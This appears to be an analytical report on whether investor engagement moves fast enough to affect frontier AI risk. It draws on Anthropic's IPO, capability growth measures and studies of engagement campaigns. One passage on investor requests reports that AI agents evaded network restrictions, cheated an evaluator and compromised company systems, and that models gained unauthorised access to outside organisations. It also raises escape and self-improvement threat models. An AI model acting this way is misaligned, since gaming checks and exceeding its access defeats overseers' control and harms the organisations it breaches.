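# Is Investor Engagement Too Slow to Matter for Frontier AI Risk?

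## What investor engagement is and what it would have to achieve

Investor engagement is dialogue in which a company's owners, or the people who manage money for them, ask the company for a specific change. A pension fund may ask an oil company for an emissions target, or a retailer for an audit of its suppliers. In recent years investors have also engaged companies on artificial intelligence, including frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the small group of firms that build the most capable general models at any given time.

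Engagement is one tool of stewardship, which means using an owner's rights and influence to shape how a company behaves. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network that dates from 2006, defines engagement by its purpose. A meeting, call or letter counts if the investor wants the company to change its practices or disclosure. Sending a questionnaire only to inform a decision to buy or sell does not count, and neither does sitting silently through an annual meeting.

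AI is a recent subject for investor engagement. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews. It notes that people working on AI governance pay little attention to what investors could do.

### Who the investors are and what rights they hold

Pension funds hold savings for their members, and most hire asset managers to choose the shares. The manager then usually votes those shares and talks to the company, though the fund can still instruct or dismiss the manager. An index fund buys every company in a market index, so its manager cannot sell a stock because it disapproves of the company, and can only vote and talk to the company.

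Shareholders in a listed company can vote on directors and often on executive pay. In many countries they can also put proposals to the annual meeting, though votes on these are usually advisory. At large technology companies shareholders have less influence than these rights suggest, because founders often hold shares with extra votes. *Shareholder AI activism*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, attributes the defeat of early shareholder initiatives on AI to the companies' unusual governance arrangements. Bondholders have no vote, but they can decline to lend when the company wants to borrow again.

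Venture investors buy into private companies, often in return for a board seat, sometimes control, and any other rights they can negotiate. Strategic corporate backers, such as Microsoft at OpenAI or Amazon and Google at Anthropic, are also suppliers, customers or rivals of the developer, so their leverage comes as much from computing contracts as from shares. These two groups are the investors closest to decisions about models, but their large, concentrated bets on the developer's growth give them less reason than most to ask it to slow down.

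Pension funds tend to be at the other extreme. New York City comptroller Mark Levine oversees pension funds with about $330 billion. In October 2026, the city had under $10 million of exposure to Anthropic through private markets, according to *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, an article by the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻 that cites CNBC. That is at most about 0.003% of the total. Pension funds usually own stakes like this through a venture or private equity fund, whose manager holds any rights that come with the shares.

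### An engagement, step by step

An investor with thousands of holdings can talk seriously to only a few companies, so it first chooses which ones. PRI lists the usual criteria: the largest holdings, the most exposed sectors, and companies that rank at the bottom of a benchmark or are in the middle of a scandal. The investor then sets a goal, ideally one an outsider could verify, and records who promised what.

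The dialogue may start with the investor relations department and move up to directors. Several investors often make a request together, which is called coordinated engagement. A lead investor talks to the company, and the others add their names and influence to the request. The World Benchmarking Alliance's Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which PRI presents as a model, works on AI this way.

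If talks fail, the investor can escalate. It can write to the board, recruit other investors, go to the press, file a shareholder proposal, vote against the directors responsible, nominate its own candidates, sue, or threaten to sell. The order varies by country. At each stage the company may agree, refuse, offer something smaller, or say it is looking into the matter.

The last step is to check whether anything changed, and the standards for doing so are loose. Hermes EOS, a firm that engages companies on behalf of investors, scores each request against four milestones: the firm has raised the concern, the company has acknowledged it, the company has a credible strategy, and the company has carried out the strategy. Regnan, an Australian firm in the same business, also assesses how far its own pressure caused the change, which is harder to determine. The *UK Stewardship Code 2026 guidance*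 is much less demanding and lets an investor report progress and next steps in an unfinished conversation as an "outcome".

All of this assumes that investors have enough time. In its *Feedback statement* (2025) on the revision of that code, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) accepts that success may come only after several years of sustained engagement.

Anthropic's stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 compressed the sequence into weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that the company had filed confidentially for the listing in June. In mid-September SOC Investment Group, a US organisation that works with union-linked pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay it (Investing.com, *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). The group wrote to the boards of three banks selling the shares on 21 October,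 and to the investors who might buy them on 10 November. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* page collects the letters. Writing to the banks or to potential buyers does not require owning any Anthropic shares.

Levine's own letter went out in the week of 12 October. He wanted Anthropic to pause the listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported that the company had opened a line of communication with him by 16 October. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

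One day before its contact with Levine became public, Anthropic announced that it had given METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the same access as an employee, according to *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 金融界. It would be a mistake to credit the comptroller's letter for this, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that kind of access in September, weeks before Levine wrote. Counting successes by what a company does after a letter arrives will regularly lead to this mistake.

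### What an investor could ask for

The harm at issue is severe and large in scale, whether it comes from misuse, accident or loss of human control. Someone might steal a model and use it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or a system might escape control and pursue its own goals. Both dangers arise while a company is developing a model, before any customer uses it, a point central to the argument of *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on developers' legal duties. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild example. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers saw some of the traffic in May but understood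 it only after an audit in July. A further fear is recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor without people. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a possible route out of human control.

An investor who takes this seriously could make at least five requests.

- A published safety framework, in which the developer says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has one, its Responsible Scaling Policy.
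- Board oversight, meaning directors whose job includes the safety of models. It is rarer than one might expect in companies generally: Abrams, writing for PRI in 2026, cites an analysis of more than 3,000 US-listed companies in which only about 8% disclosed any board-level oversight of AI.
- Testing by outsiders, with enough access to find something the company would rather not hear.
- Incident reporting. After OpenAI's disclosure Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Without a duty to look and to tell, investors depend on a rival's embarrassment to prompt the search.
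- Delay of a release until the company has fixed a particular problem. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a way to test whether a company could bear it: ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, with the computing bills still running.

### Disclosure, policy and conduct

Engagement reports tend to list three different kinds of result as successes. A disclosure is information the company did not give before. A policy is a rule the company adopts for itself. A change in conduct means that a frontier developer trains or releases something different from what it otherwise would have, or does so later or under tighter limits. Only a change in conduct reduces the risk directly, but disclosures and policies help if they lead to one.

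Existing scorecards were built for other industries and don't clearly distinguish changes in governance or disclosure from changes in products. PRI's sample objectives for an engagement include a human rights policy, a whistleblowing system, a better mix of skills on the board and more information for the market, all of which a company could achieve without changing a product.

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments justify going ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make some risk unavoidable anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to elect a majority of the directors, must also approve the assessment. Sharma rightly calls these safeguards substantive, but nobody can tell from the policy whether they would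 hold back a model in a quarter when the company was about to miss its revenue target, because that depends on how the company behaves.

There is still a respectable case for asking for disclosure first. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a laboratory could, as early as next week, publish the names of the people with power to stop a model, without its rivals' agreement and without slowing down. They also caution that publishing names is not enough for accountability. A record obliges somebody to explain a decision, but the explanation must also be able to have consequences.

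Most investors have so far stopped at the first two results. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), a consultancy's review of 65 large investment managers, found that their expectations centre on board skills, policy frameworks and disclosure. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* reports that stewardship leaders at institutions managing $55 trillion wanted to understand how boards oversee AI. Even SOC Investment Group, which tried to delay a listing on safety grounds, has filed proposals for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle asking only how much money their AI spending earns.

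### Why a diversified owner might care

The usual explanation for why a shareholder would want less of something profitable is that it could harm other companies the shareholder owns. A large pension fund holds a slice of nearly the whole economy, which makes it a "universal owner", so it bears the losses that one of its companies inflicts on the others. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) distinguishes idiosyncratic risks, which affect a single holding, from systemic risks, which affect holdings across sectors and countries. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, adds that for investors exposed to systemic risks, absolute returns matter as well as performance relative to others.

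Suppose, for illustration, that a hurried release would add $100 billion to a developer's value and carry a 1% chance of a disaster that costs other companies $30 trillion, an expected loss of $300 billion. A founder who owns a tenth of the developer and little else would gain $10 billion. A fund that owns 1% of every company would gain $1 billion on the developer and lose $3 billion, on average, on the rest. The release would therefore benefit the founder and hurt the fund, though both are shareholders in the developer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent described the founder's incentive, saying that developers stand to gain trillions from AI that can automate the economy and that nobody would hold them liable for the casualties if it led to human extinction.

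*Technology governance shareholder activism*, a study of annual meeting documents at fifty large technology firms, starts from the same premise, that shareholders should want less socially harmful technology than executives do. The study found that proposals to steer technology away from such harm grew quickly after 2015 and made up a fifth of all shareholder initiatives by 2024.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, AI may also raise the profits of every other company in the portfolio, and a fund that expects those gains to exceed $300 billion should want the release hurried. The result depends on the 1% figure, which nobody can measure well. Second, some funds have a direct financial interest in speed. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that several of the biggest US public plans stood to profit from the listing.

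The second problem is that an investor who pays for a campaign shares the benefit with investors who did not pay. The standard remedy is for investors to act in groups, but the groups need the largest holders, and *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), from the campaign organisation Majority Action, describes the biggest US asset managers as conspicuously quiet on the subject. Under certain assumptions, a diversified owner has a motive to engage, but it may not act on it.

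### When a request is too slow

An investor's request is too slow if the company makes the decision the request was meant to influence before it answers. A company answers when it does what the investor asked or makes clear that it will not. Anthropic contacted Levine within four days of his letter, but that was only an acknowledgement, so it does not show whether his request was in time.

Applying the definition requires identifying the decision that matters, which is often not the most visible one. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. They count something as control only if people can use it "while intervention can still alter the outcome". By that standard, a demand to delay a release could come months before the launch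 and still be too late, because the danger can already exist during development. OpenAI's agents reached outside systems during internal work, so delaying the public release would not have stopped them.

Other requests have no single deadline. An investor who wants a safety framework may get one too late to affect the current model but still affect the next, provided the framework covers it. How much this matters depends on how much more capable the next model is and how soon it is released.

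A request that the company refuses is also different from one that arrives too late. Levine sent his letter about five weeks before the shares went on sale. The company had time to change course but went ahead with the sale. An earlier letter would not have helped him, because he needed a bigger stake or a right to block the sale. By contrast, an investor whose request arrives after a training run has begun needs to start earlier or word the request to cover the next run as well.

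## How fast frontier AI changes

METR, the non-profit that Anthropic promised employee-level access, publishes the best-known measure of how fast models improve. It gives people and AI agents the same self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and scores the results automatically. The people have about five years of relevant experience on average and work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the staff then fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success on a task from the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

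A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human testers start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, so an eight-hour horizon falls well short of a day's work by someone who knows the project.

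### From under an hour to 27 hours

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At the new rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate, and a two-year investor campaign would span six or seven doublings.

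These figures don't quite fit together. Growth from 50 minutes to 27 hours in twenty months is five doublings, or one every four months. A steady doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced about 39 hours. The main reason for caution is that the two readings come from different tasks. In January 2026, METR had already enlarged its original set from 170 tasks to 228, and it reported that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included (METR, 2026). Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had a measured human time, and METR estimated the others. By May, METR warned that readings above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

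*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much noise this adds. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

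METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the testers were unusually fast or slow.

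Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple may not always represent the same gain in ability, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly the same difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes progress before 2025 look faster than it was, but it does not account for the recent speed-up, because the best models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by March 2025.

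### Two other measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score of 161, ProPakistani reported. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a gain of 13 points in five months, compared with the trend of about 14 points a year since late 2024 that Epoch estimated in September.

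Epoch changed its scoring method in November, but this moved recent models' scores by only about a point on average. A better reason for caution is that Fable 5.2 is, as Bogaart and colleagues put it, just one data point. The index also has no natural unit, so nobody can say what 13 points means in the way they can for an extra day of work.

Leading models are soon overtaken. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

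In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 23% of the research tasks given to them in March that would take a person two to four hours, and 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the agents, these percentages understate the improvement.

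### How often a new model arrives

For an investor, the time between model releases matters as much as how much each model improves. The table lists the main general-purpose models the three companies have released since December 2025. A date marked "by" is the day METR published its measurement, when the model was already out.

| Released | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
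| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| By 10 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| By 15 April | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 23 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |
| Spring | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, then Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |
| Summer | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Summer | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 |
| Early September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
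| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

If the releases between two firm dates were evenly spaced, the twelve gaps between successive Anthropic or OpenAI models range from about 1.3 to 2.5 months, with a median of about two months. The firmer dates are those for GPT-5.5 (*AI Benchmark Report*, 2026), Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra (Latent Space). Cotra puts the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at two and a half months.

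The table includes Google but the median does not, because Google sells Gemini 4 in several versions and it is hard to say which is the flagship. Neon was only a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon, at about 17% lower cost per task. Leaving out specialised models such as GPT-5.3-Codex makes the gap look longer.

Two months is very little time to influence a particular model. A company decides to train a model well before it decides to release it, and it is usually working on the next model while it sells the current one. An investor who reads about a launch and writes to the board is probably too late to influence the next launch as well. But companies start large training runs less often than they launch models. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about ten weeks, which suggests further work on an existing model more than a new model trained from scratch.

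Companies make other decisions once a year or less often. They set budgets annually, order data centres years ahead, and elect directors for terms of one to three years. With a new flagship model every two months, one annual budget covers about six releases. Research goals can have similar timescales. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI set a goal in autumn 2025 of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, says it met that goal, and now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

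An investor has a realistic chance of influencing decisions like these in time, and success with one of them affects every later model. But these decisions are less directly connected to the risk. A new director may do nothing about a particular dangerous model, whereas delaying its release certainly does something about it. Some decisions fall between the two kinds. For example, a company writes a safety framework once and revises it occasionally, but has to apply it to each new model.

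### What the numbers leave out

None of this measures risk, because a more capable model with good safeguards can be safer than a weaker one that anybody can download and modify. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, attack recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test. It broke into six of them without human input, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same approach failed against Chrome. It was not the most capable model at the time, and an investor who persuaded Anthropic or OpenAI to hold back a release would not have affected GLM-5.3.

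Benchmarks can also stop being useful within months. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose top tier was meant to last. Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026, and Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest versions, and the test could no longer distinguish good models from better ones. If an investor ties a request to a named benchmark score, that score may be meaningless by the time the company replies.

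Tests that involve judgment take AI models the longest to pass. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index.

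### Will the pace hold?

The best evidence for a faster pace comes from METR, which had access to non-public information at Anthropic. It concluded in November that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

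METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the gain but had no decisive evidence of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Anthropic's new shareholders therefore cannot easily check the cause either, though no other question affects more how long they have to engage.

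Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues the opposite, using OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. He looks at the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, a stricter test than the usual 50%. Extrapolating from METR's and Epoch's measures gives 26.7 hours for 1 September, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

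This is a serious objection to reading the METR chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an ordinary workplace, but a weaker argument about danger. A model that fails often can still do damage if its user can keep retrying, and the Firefox attacks needed only one success per version. Naam considers the reply that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies whose data he uses.

Slowing growth in computing power is another reason to expect frontier AI to change less quickly. Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since, though Epoch cautions that any further slowing may only be a lull between generations of chips.

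The companies could also choose to slow down. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. If Naam is right about a slowdown, each new model adds less than the charts suggest, but new models still arrive about every two months. Of the two slowdowns, only the one Pachocki wants would give investors more time between models.

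## How long coordinated campaigns take and how often they succeed

Frontier developers release a new flagship model about every two months. The coordinated campaigns that researchers have studied most closely lasted 795 days on average (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026, *Coordinated Engagements*). That is about 26 months, enough time for thirteen models at that pace. The average measures how long the campaigns lasted, which can differ a great deal from how long the companies took to change.

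PRI gave the three researchers its records of 31 projects that its staff had coordinated. The projects began between 2007 and 2015, and all but one had ended by December 2018. In each, a group of investors asked a list of companies to do the same thing, such as publish data on their water use or tighten their rules against bribery. In total, 224 investors from 24 countries, who together managed $23 trillion, approached 960 listed companies in 63 countries.

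Dimson and colleagues count the dialogue with one company in one project as one engagement. PRI recorded outcomes for 1,077 engagements in 28 of the projects. The projects' success rates averaged 52.7%, but this average gives a project with eight companies the same weight as one with 123. If every engagement counts equally, the rate drops to about 45%, because several of the largest projects did poorly.

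Success rates for single projects ranged from 0% to 100%, and the investors had little to do with either extreme. The project with no successes asked eight companies in 2012 to report their effect on forests, but the companies lacked the data that the reporting framework required. The project with a 100% success rate concerned the climate lobbying of 19 companies between 2015 and 2018. Dimson and colleagues attributed its success to worldwide support for limiting warming to 2°C, which put pressure on those companies whether or not investors wrote to them.

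### What counted as a success

In 14 of the 28 projects, PRI and the investors used scorecards to grade each company before and after the engagement on matters such as its policies, its disclosure and how far it had put the policies into practice. Any rise in the score counted as a success, so a company that published its first policy and then ignored it could count the same as one that changed how it operated. The other 14 projects used a simpler test, such as whether the company had answered a questionnaire, joined an initiative or started a programme to cut emissions.

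Averaged across projects, the success rate was 72% with scorecards and 33% without. Part of the gap may be real, because the scorecard projects tended to be longer and more thorough. But success is also easier to achieve when any improvement counts.

The scoring could fit the dialogue loosely, as in a project on employee relations in retail companies that PRI started in October 2012. A committee of 11 investors chose the companies, commissioned research and recruited supporters. The first letters went out between January and April 2014, more than 14 months after the project started, and the investors followed up with calls and meetings until the end of 2015. To judge success, a consultant compared each company's record in 2013–2015 with its record in 2011–2012, and found that 60% of the 25 companies had improved. The "after" period began a year before any company had received a letter, so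 a retailer that improved its training in 2013 for its own reasons could have counted as a success for the investors.

Another project, in 2011, targeted 91 companies because their climate disclosures scored in the bottom quarter of a ranking. The investors wrote in April, asked for better answers by 31 May, and counted a company as a success if it had left the bottom quarter by the end of the year. Only 26% had. Even that figure may overstate the campaign's effect, since some companies in any bottom quarter will leave it the following year without help, because they had scored unusually badly the year before.

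### Short projects and long ones

All the engagements in a project share the same start and end dates, so the records look identical for a company that agreed in the second month and one that agreed in the thirtieth. The 795 days also include the preparation before the first letter, which took more than a third of the total in the retail project. The figure therefore overstates how long a willing company needed. For a company that never agreed, the records contain no waiting time.

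Dimson and colleagues publish the dates and success rate of each project, so readers can check whether short campaigns did worse. The table groups 27 of the projects by length and omits one on palm oil growers that was still running.

| Length of project | Projects | Average success rate | With lead investors | With scorecards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a year | 8 | 26% | 1 | 0 |
| One year to 1,000 days | 9 | 51% | 4 | 3 |
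| More than 1,000 days | 10 | 72% | 8 | 10 |

The short projects did much worse, but they also differed from the long ones in leadership and scoring, as the last two columns show. Almost all the short projects were mass mailings that asked companies to fill in an annual questionnaire or renew a commitment to the United Nations. Only one of the eight had lead investors, and none used a scorecard. All the long ones used scorecards, and most had a lead investor. Twenty-seven projects are too few to separate the effects of length, leadership and scoring, so these results don't establish that companies need about three years to change.

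The short projects may have failed because investors put little work into them, or because a company needs two or three years of meetings before it acts. The project records fit both explanations. A well-staffed campaign on AI could succeed quickly if the first is right, but more staff will not help much if the second is.

Some requests continued after even the long projects ended. PRI's campaign against corruption ran from March 2010 to March 2013, and a second phase began the next day and lasted until June 2015. Dimson and colleagues note that investors from different countries may also take time to agree on a common aim, and that the delay can weaken an engagement on a time-sensitive issue.

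### What a lead investor adds

Until the end of 2009, every investor in a PRI project had the same duties. With 26 investors in an average engagement, each had a reason to leave the work to the others. In 2010, PRI began to name lead investors, who also had to research the company and report back. From June 2012, it named them in nearly every new project, with their duties in writing. Three-quarters of the engagements with a lead investor had only one.

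The success rate was 72.6% with a lead investor and 32.8% without one. After adjusting for the company's size, finances, country and industry and for the mix of investors, Dimson and colleagues estimate that having a lead investor raised the success rate by 23 to 31 percentage points.

The researchers have two good arguments that the structure caused the gain. First, PRI's staff decided which projects had leads, so keen investors could not choose the better structure for themselves. Second, about 41% of the engagements in leaderless projects included at least one investor who resembled a lead, such as a fund manager from the company's own country with its own engagement staff. Those engagements did no better than the rest, so having a capable investor in the group made no measurable difference unless it had been assigned to lead.

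The size of the gain is less certain than the estimates suggest, because of three other differences between the projects.

The first is timing. Nearly all the later projects had leads, so if companies in general became more willing to act on social and environmental issues, that would look like an effect of leadership. When the researchers look only at projects that began between January 2010 and May 2012, when PRI was using both structures, they still find a gain of 24 points, but that comparison includes only three projects with leads.

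The scoring method is a more serious problem. Of the 14 projects that had leads and recorded outcomes, 12 used scorecards, while only 2 of the 14 without leads did. The two led projects without a scorecard had success rates of 32% and 0%. The gap between projects with and without leads is almost the same as the gap between projects with and without scorecards, and none of the study's checks holds the scoring method constant.

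Projects with leads also ran about twice as long, averaging roughly 1,065 days against 550, and the analysis doesn't control for project length. Leadership probably helps, since the theory is sensible and the test with look-alike leads is clever. But it probably adds less than 23 points, and some of its apparent effect may come from the extra time.

The choice of lead investor also seems to matter. Among engagements with a lead, success rates were about 24 percentage points higher when the lead came from the company's own country and about 17 points higher when it had led a PRI project before. They were about 20 points lower when the lead was a public pension fund, although success rates were higher when such funds made up a larger share of all the investors in the group. Dimson and colleagues suggest that political constraints hold public funds back as leaders.

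The most visible recent pressure on Anthropic came from New York City's comptroller and SOC Investment Group, which both represent pension funds. On this evidence, such funds would do better supporting an American asset manager that has led engagements before, but the three largest, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, had never joined a PRI project when the researchers collected their data. Investors that had led an engagement went on to attract about 9% more money a year, whether or not the engagement succeeded. That gives smaller managers a commercial reason to lead a campaign, but no extra reason to finish it quickly.

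### How long a single request takes

An earlier study by the same three researchers, summarised by Karakaş (2015) in *Active Ownership*, provides a better measure of speed. It used one large institutional investor's records of 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. Each sequence has its own dates, so the time from the first contact to the company's change is known. That time averaged nearly a year and a half, with a median of one year, and success usually took two or three contacts.

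Only 18% of the sequences succeeded. The rate was 24% for requests about corporate governance, such as changes to the board, and 13% for environmental and social ones, which also needed more contacts. The one-year median covers only the successes, so about 9% of all requests, or one in eleven, had succeeded within a year of the first contact. In a year, at the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best AI models would grow tenfold.

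In the same records, environmental and social requests succeeded 45.2% of the time when the investor acted with other investors or interested groups, and 2.8% of the time when it acted alone. The added pressure must explain some of that difference, but some probably comes from the choice of cases, because an investor has more reason to recruit allies for requests that already look promising, and allies are more willing to join those requests.

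*Tailor-to-Dyad*, a study of the people on both sides of these conversations, quotes another result from the 2015 research: sequences with repeated contact succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for those with a single contact. Persistence may well persuade companies, but the same doubt applies here, because investors are also more likely to call back when the first call went well.

*Tailor-to-Dyad* has newer data, from one organisation's seven environmental campaigns with 156 listed companies between 2018 and 2024. It identifies six combinations of circumstances associated with success and three associated with failure. These circumstances include how senior and how expert the two people in the dialogue are, and whether they stay the same. Its most useful point on speed is that a change of company representative can in effect restart the dialogue, because the investor may have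 to explain the request again and rebuild trust.

The success rate was much higher in a third set of records. *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance* (Barko, Cremers and Renneboog, 2021) covers 847 engagements by a European fund manager with 660 companies around the world between 2005 and 2014. The manager closed 60% of them as successful, which meant that, in its own view, the company had sufficiently adjusted its policy.

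One investor succeeded 18% of the time and the other, a European manager, 60%, over overlapping years and largely on environmental and social requests. The gap probably arose because the two investors asked for different things and measured success differently, not because the European manager was more than three times as persuasive. Any single success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a new campaign will achieve.

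### Changes companies would have made anyway

The figures so far don't measure the effect of engagement, because they don't show how many companies would have made the same change if nobody had asked. Neither PRI's success records nor the two investors' files include a matching group of companies that received no request.

*The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2025) describes an experiment that does. It involved a firm that compiles stock market indices, including several climate indices licensed by investors with more than $1 trillion in assets. Under the published rules of these indices, a company without an approved climate target loses weight every year and drops out by 2030. The Science Based Targets initiative checks and approves companies' emissions targets and keeps a public register of them.

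In February 2022 the index firm's chief executive wrote to the board chairs of 300 companies to remind them of the rule. The researchers had chosen these companies at random from 1,227 that had no such target. By the end of January 2023, 21.0% of the companies that received a letter had set a target or committed to setting one, compared with 15.7% of the 927 companies that did not receive one.

The letter raised the rate by 5.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 28. The index firm gained about one extra commitment for every 19 letters. If it had written to every company and counted successes as PRI did, it would have reported a success rate of 21%, but three-quarters of those successes would have happened without the letters.

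That proportion allows a rough estimate for the other studies. If three-quarters of the successes in PRI's records would also have happened anyway, the investors caused a change in about 11% of their engagements. The true figure could easily be higher, because two years of meetings should influence a company more than one letter does. It could also be lower for projects that benefited from worldwide campaigns.

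The experiment is also encouraging about speed, because a single letter had a measurable effect within a year. Heeb and Kölbel think the letter worked by drawing the chair's attention to a threat that already existed. The request was also easy to meet. The approved target was a standard product that many companies were adopting anyway, and the experiment counted a company as a success as soon as it committed, with up to two years to produce the target.

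*Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024), a working paper since updated, has a longer follow-up and reports stronger results. The share of companies that committed rose by 6.4 percentage points within two years, and reported emissions were about 18% lower after four. The drop in emissions is surprisingly large. If the letter changed the plans of only six companies in a hundred, those six could not have cut enough to lower the average by 18%. Either the letter also led companies that would have committed anyway to make deeper cuts, which is possible, or the estimate is too high.

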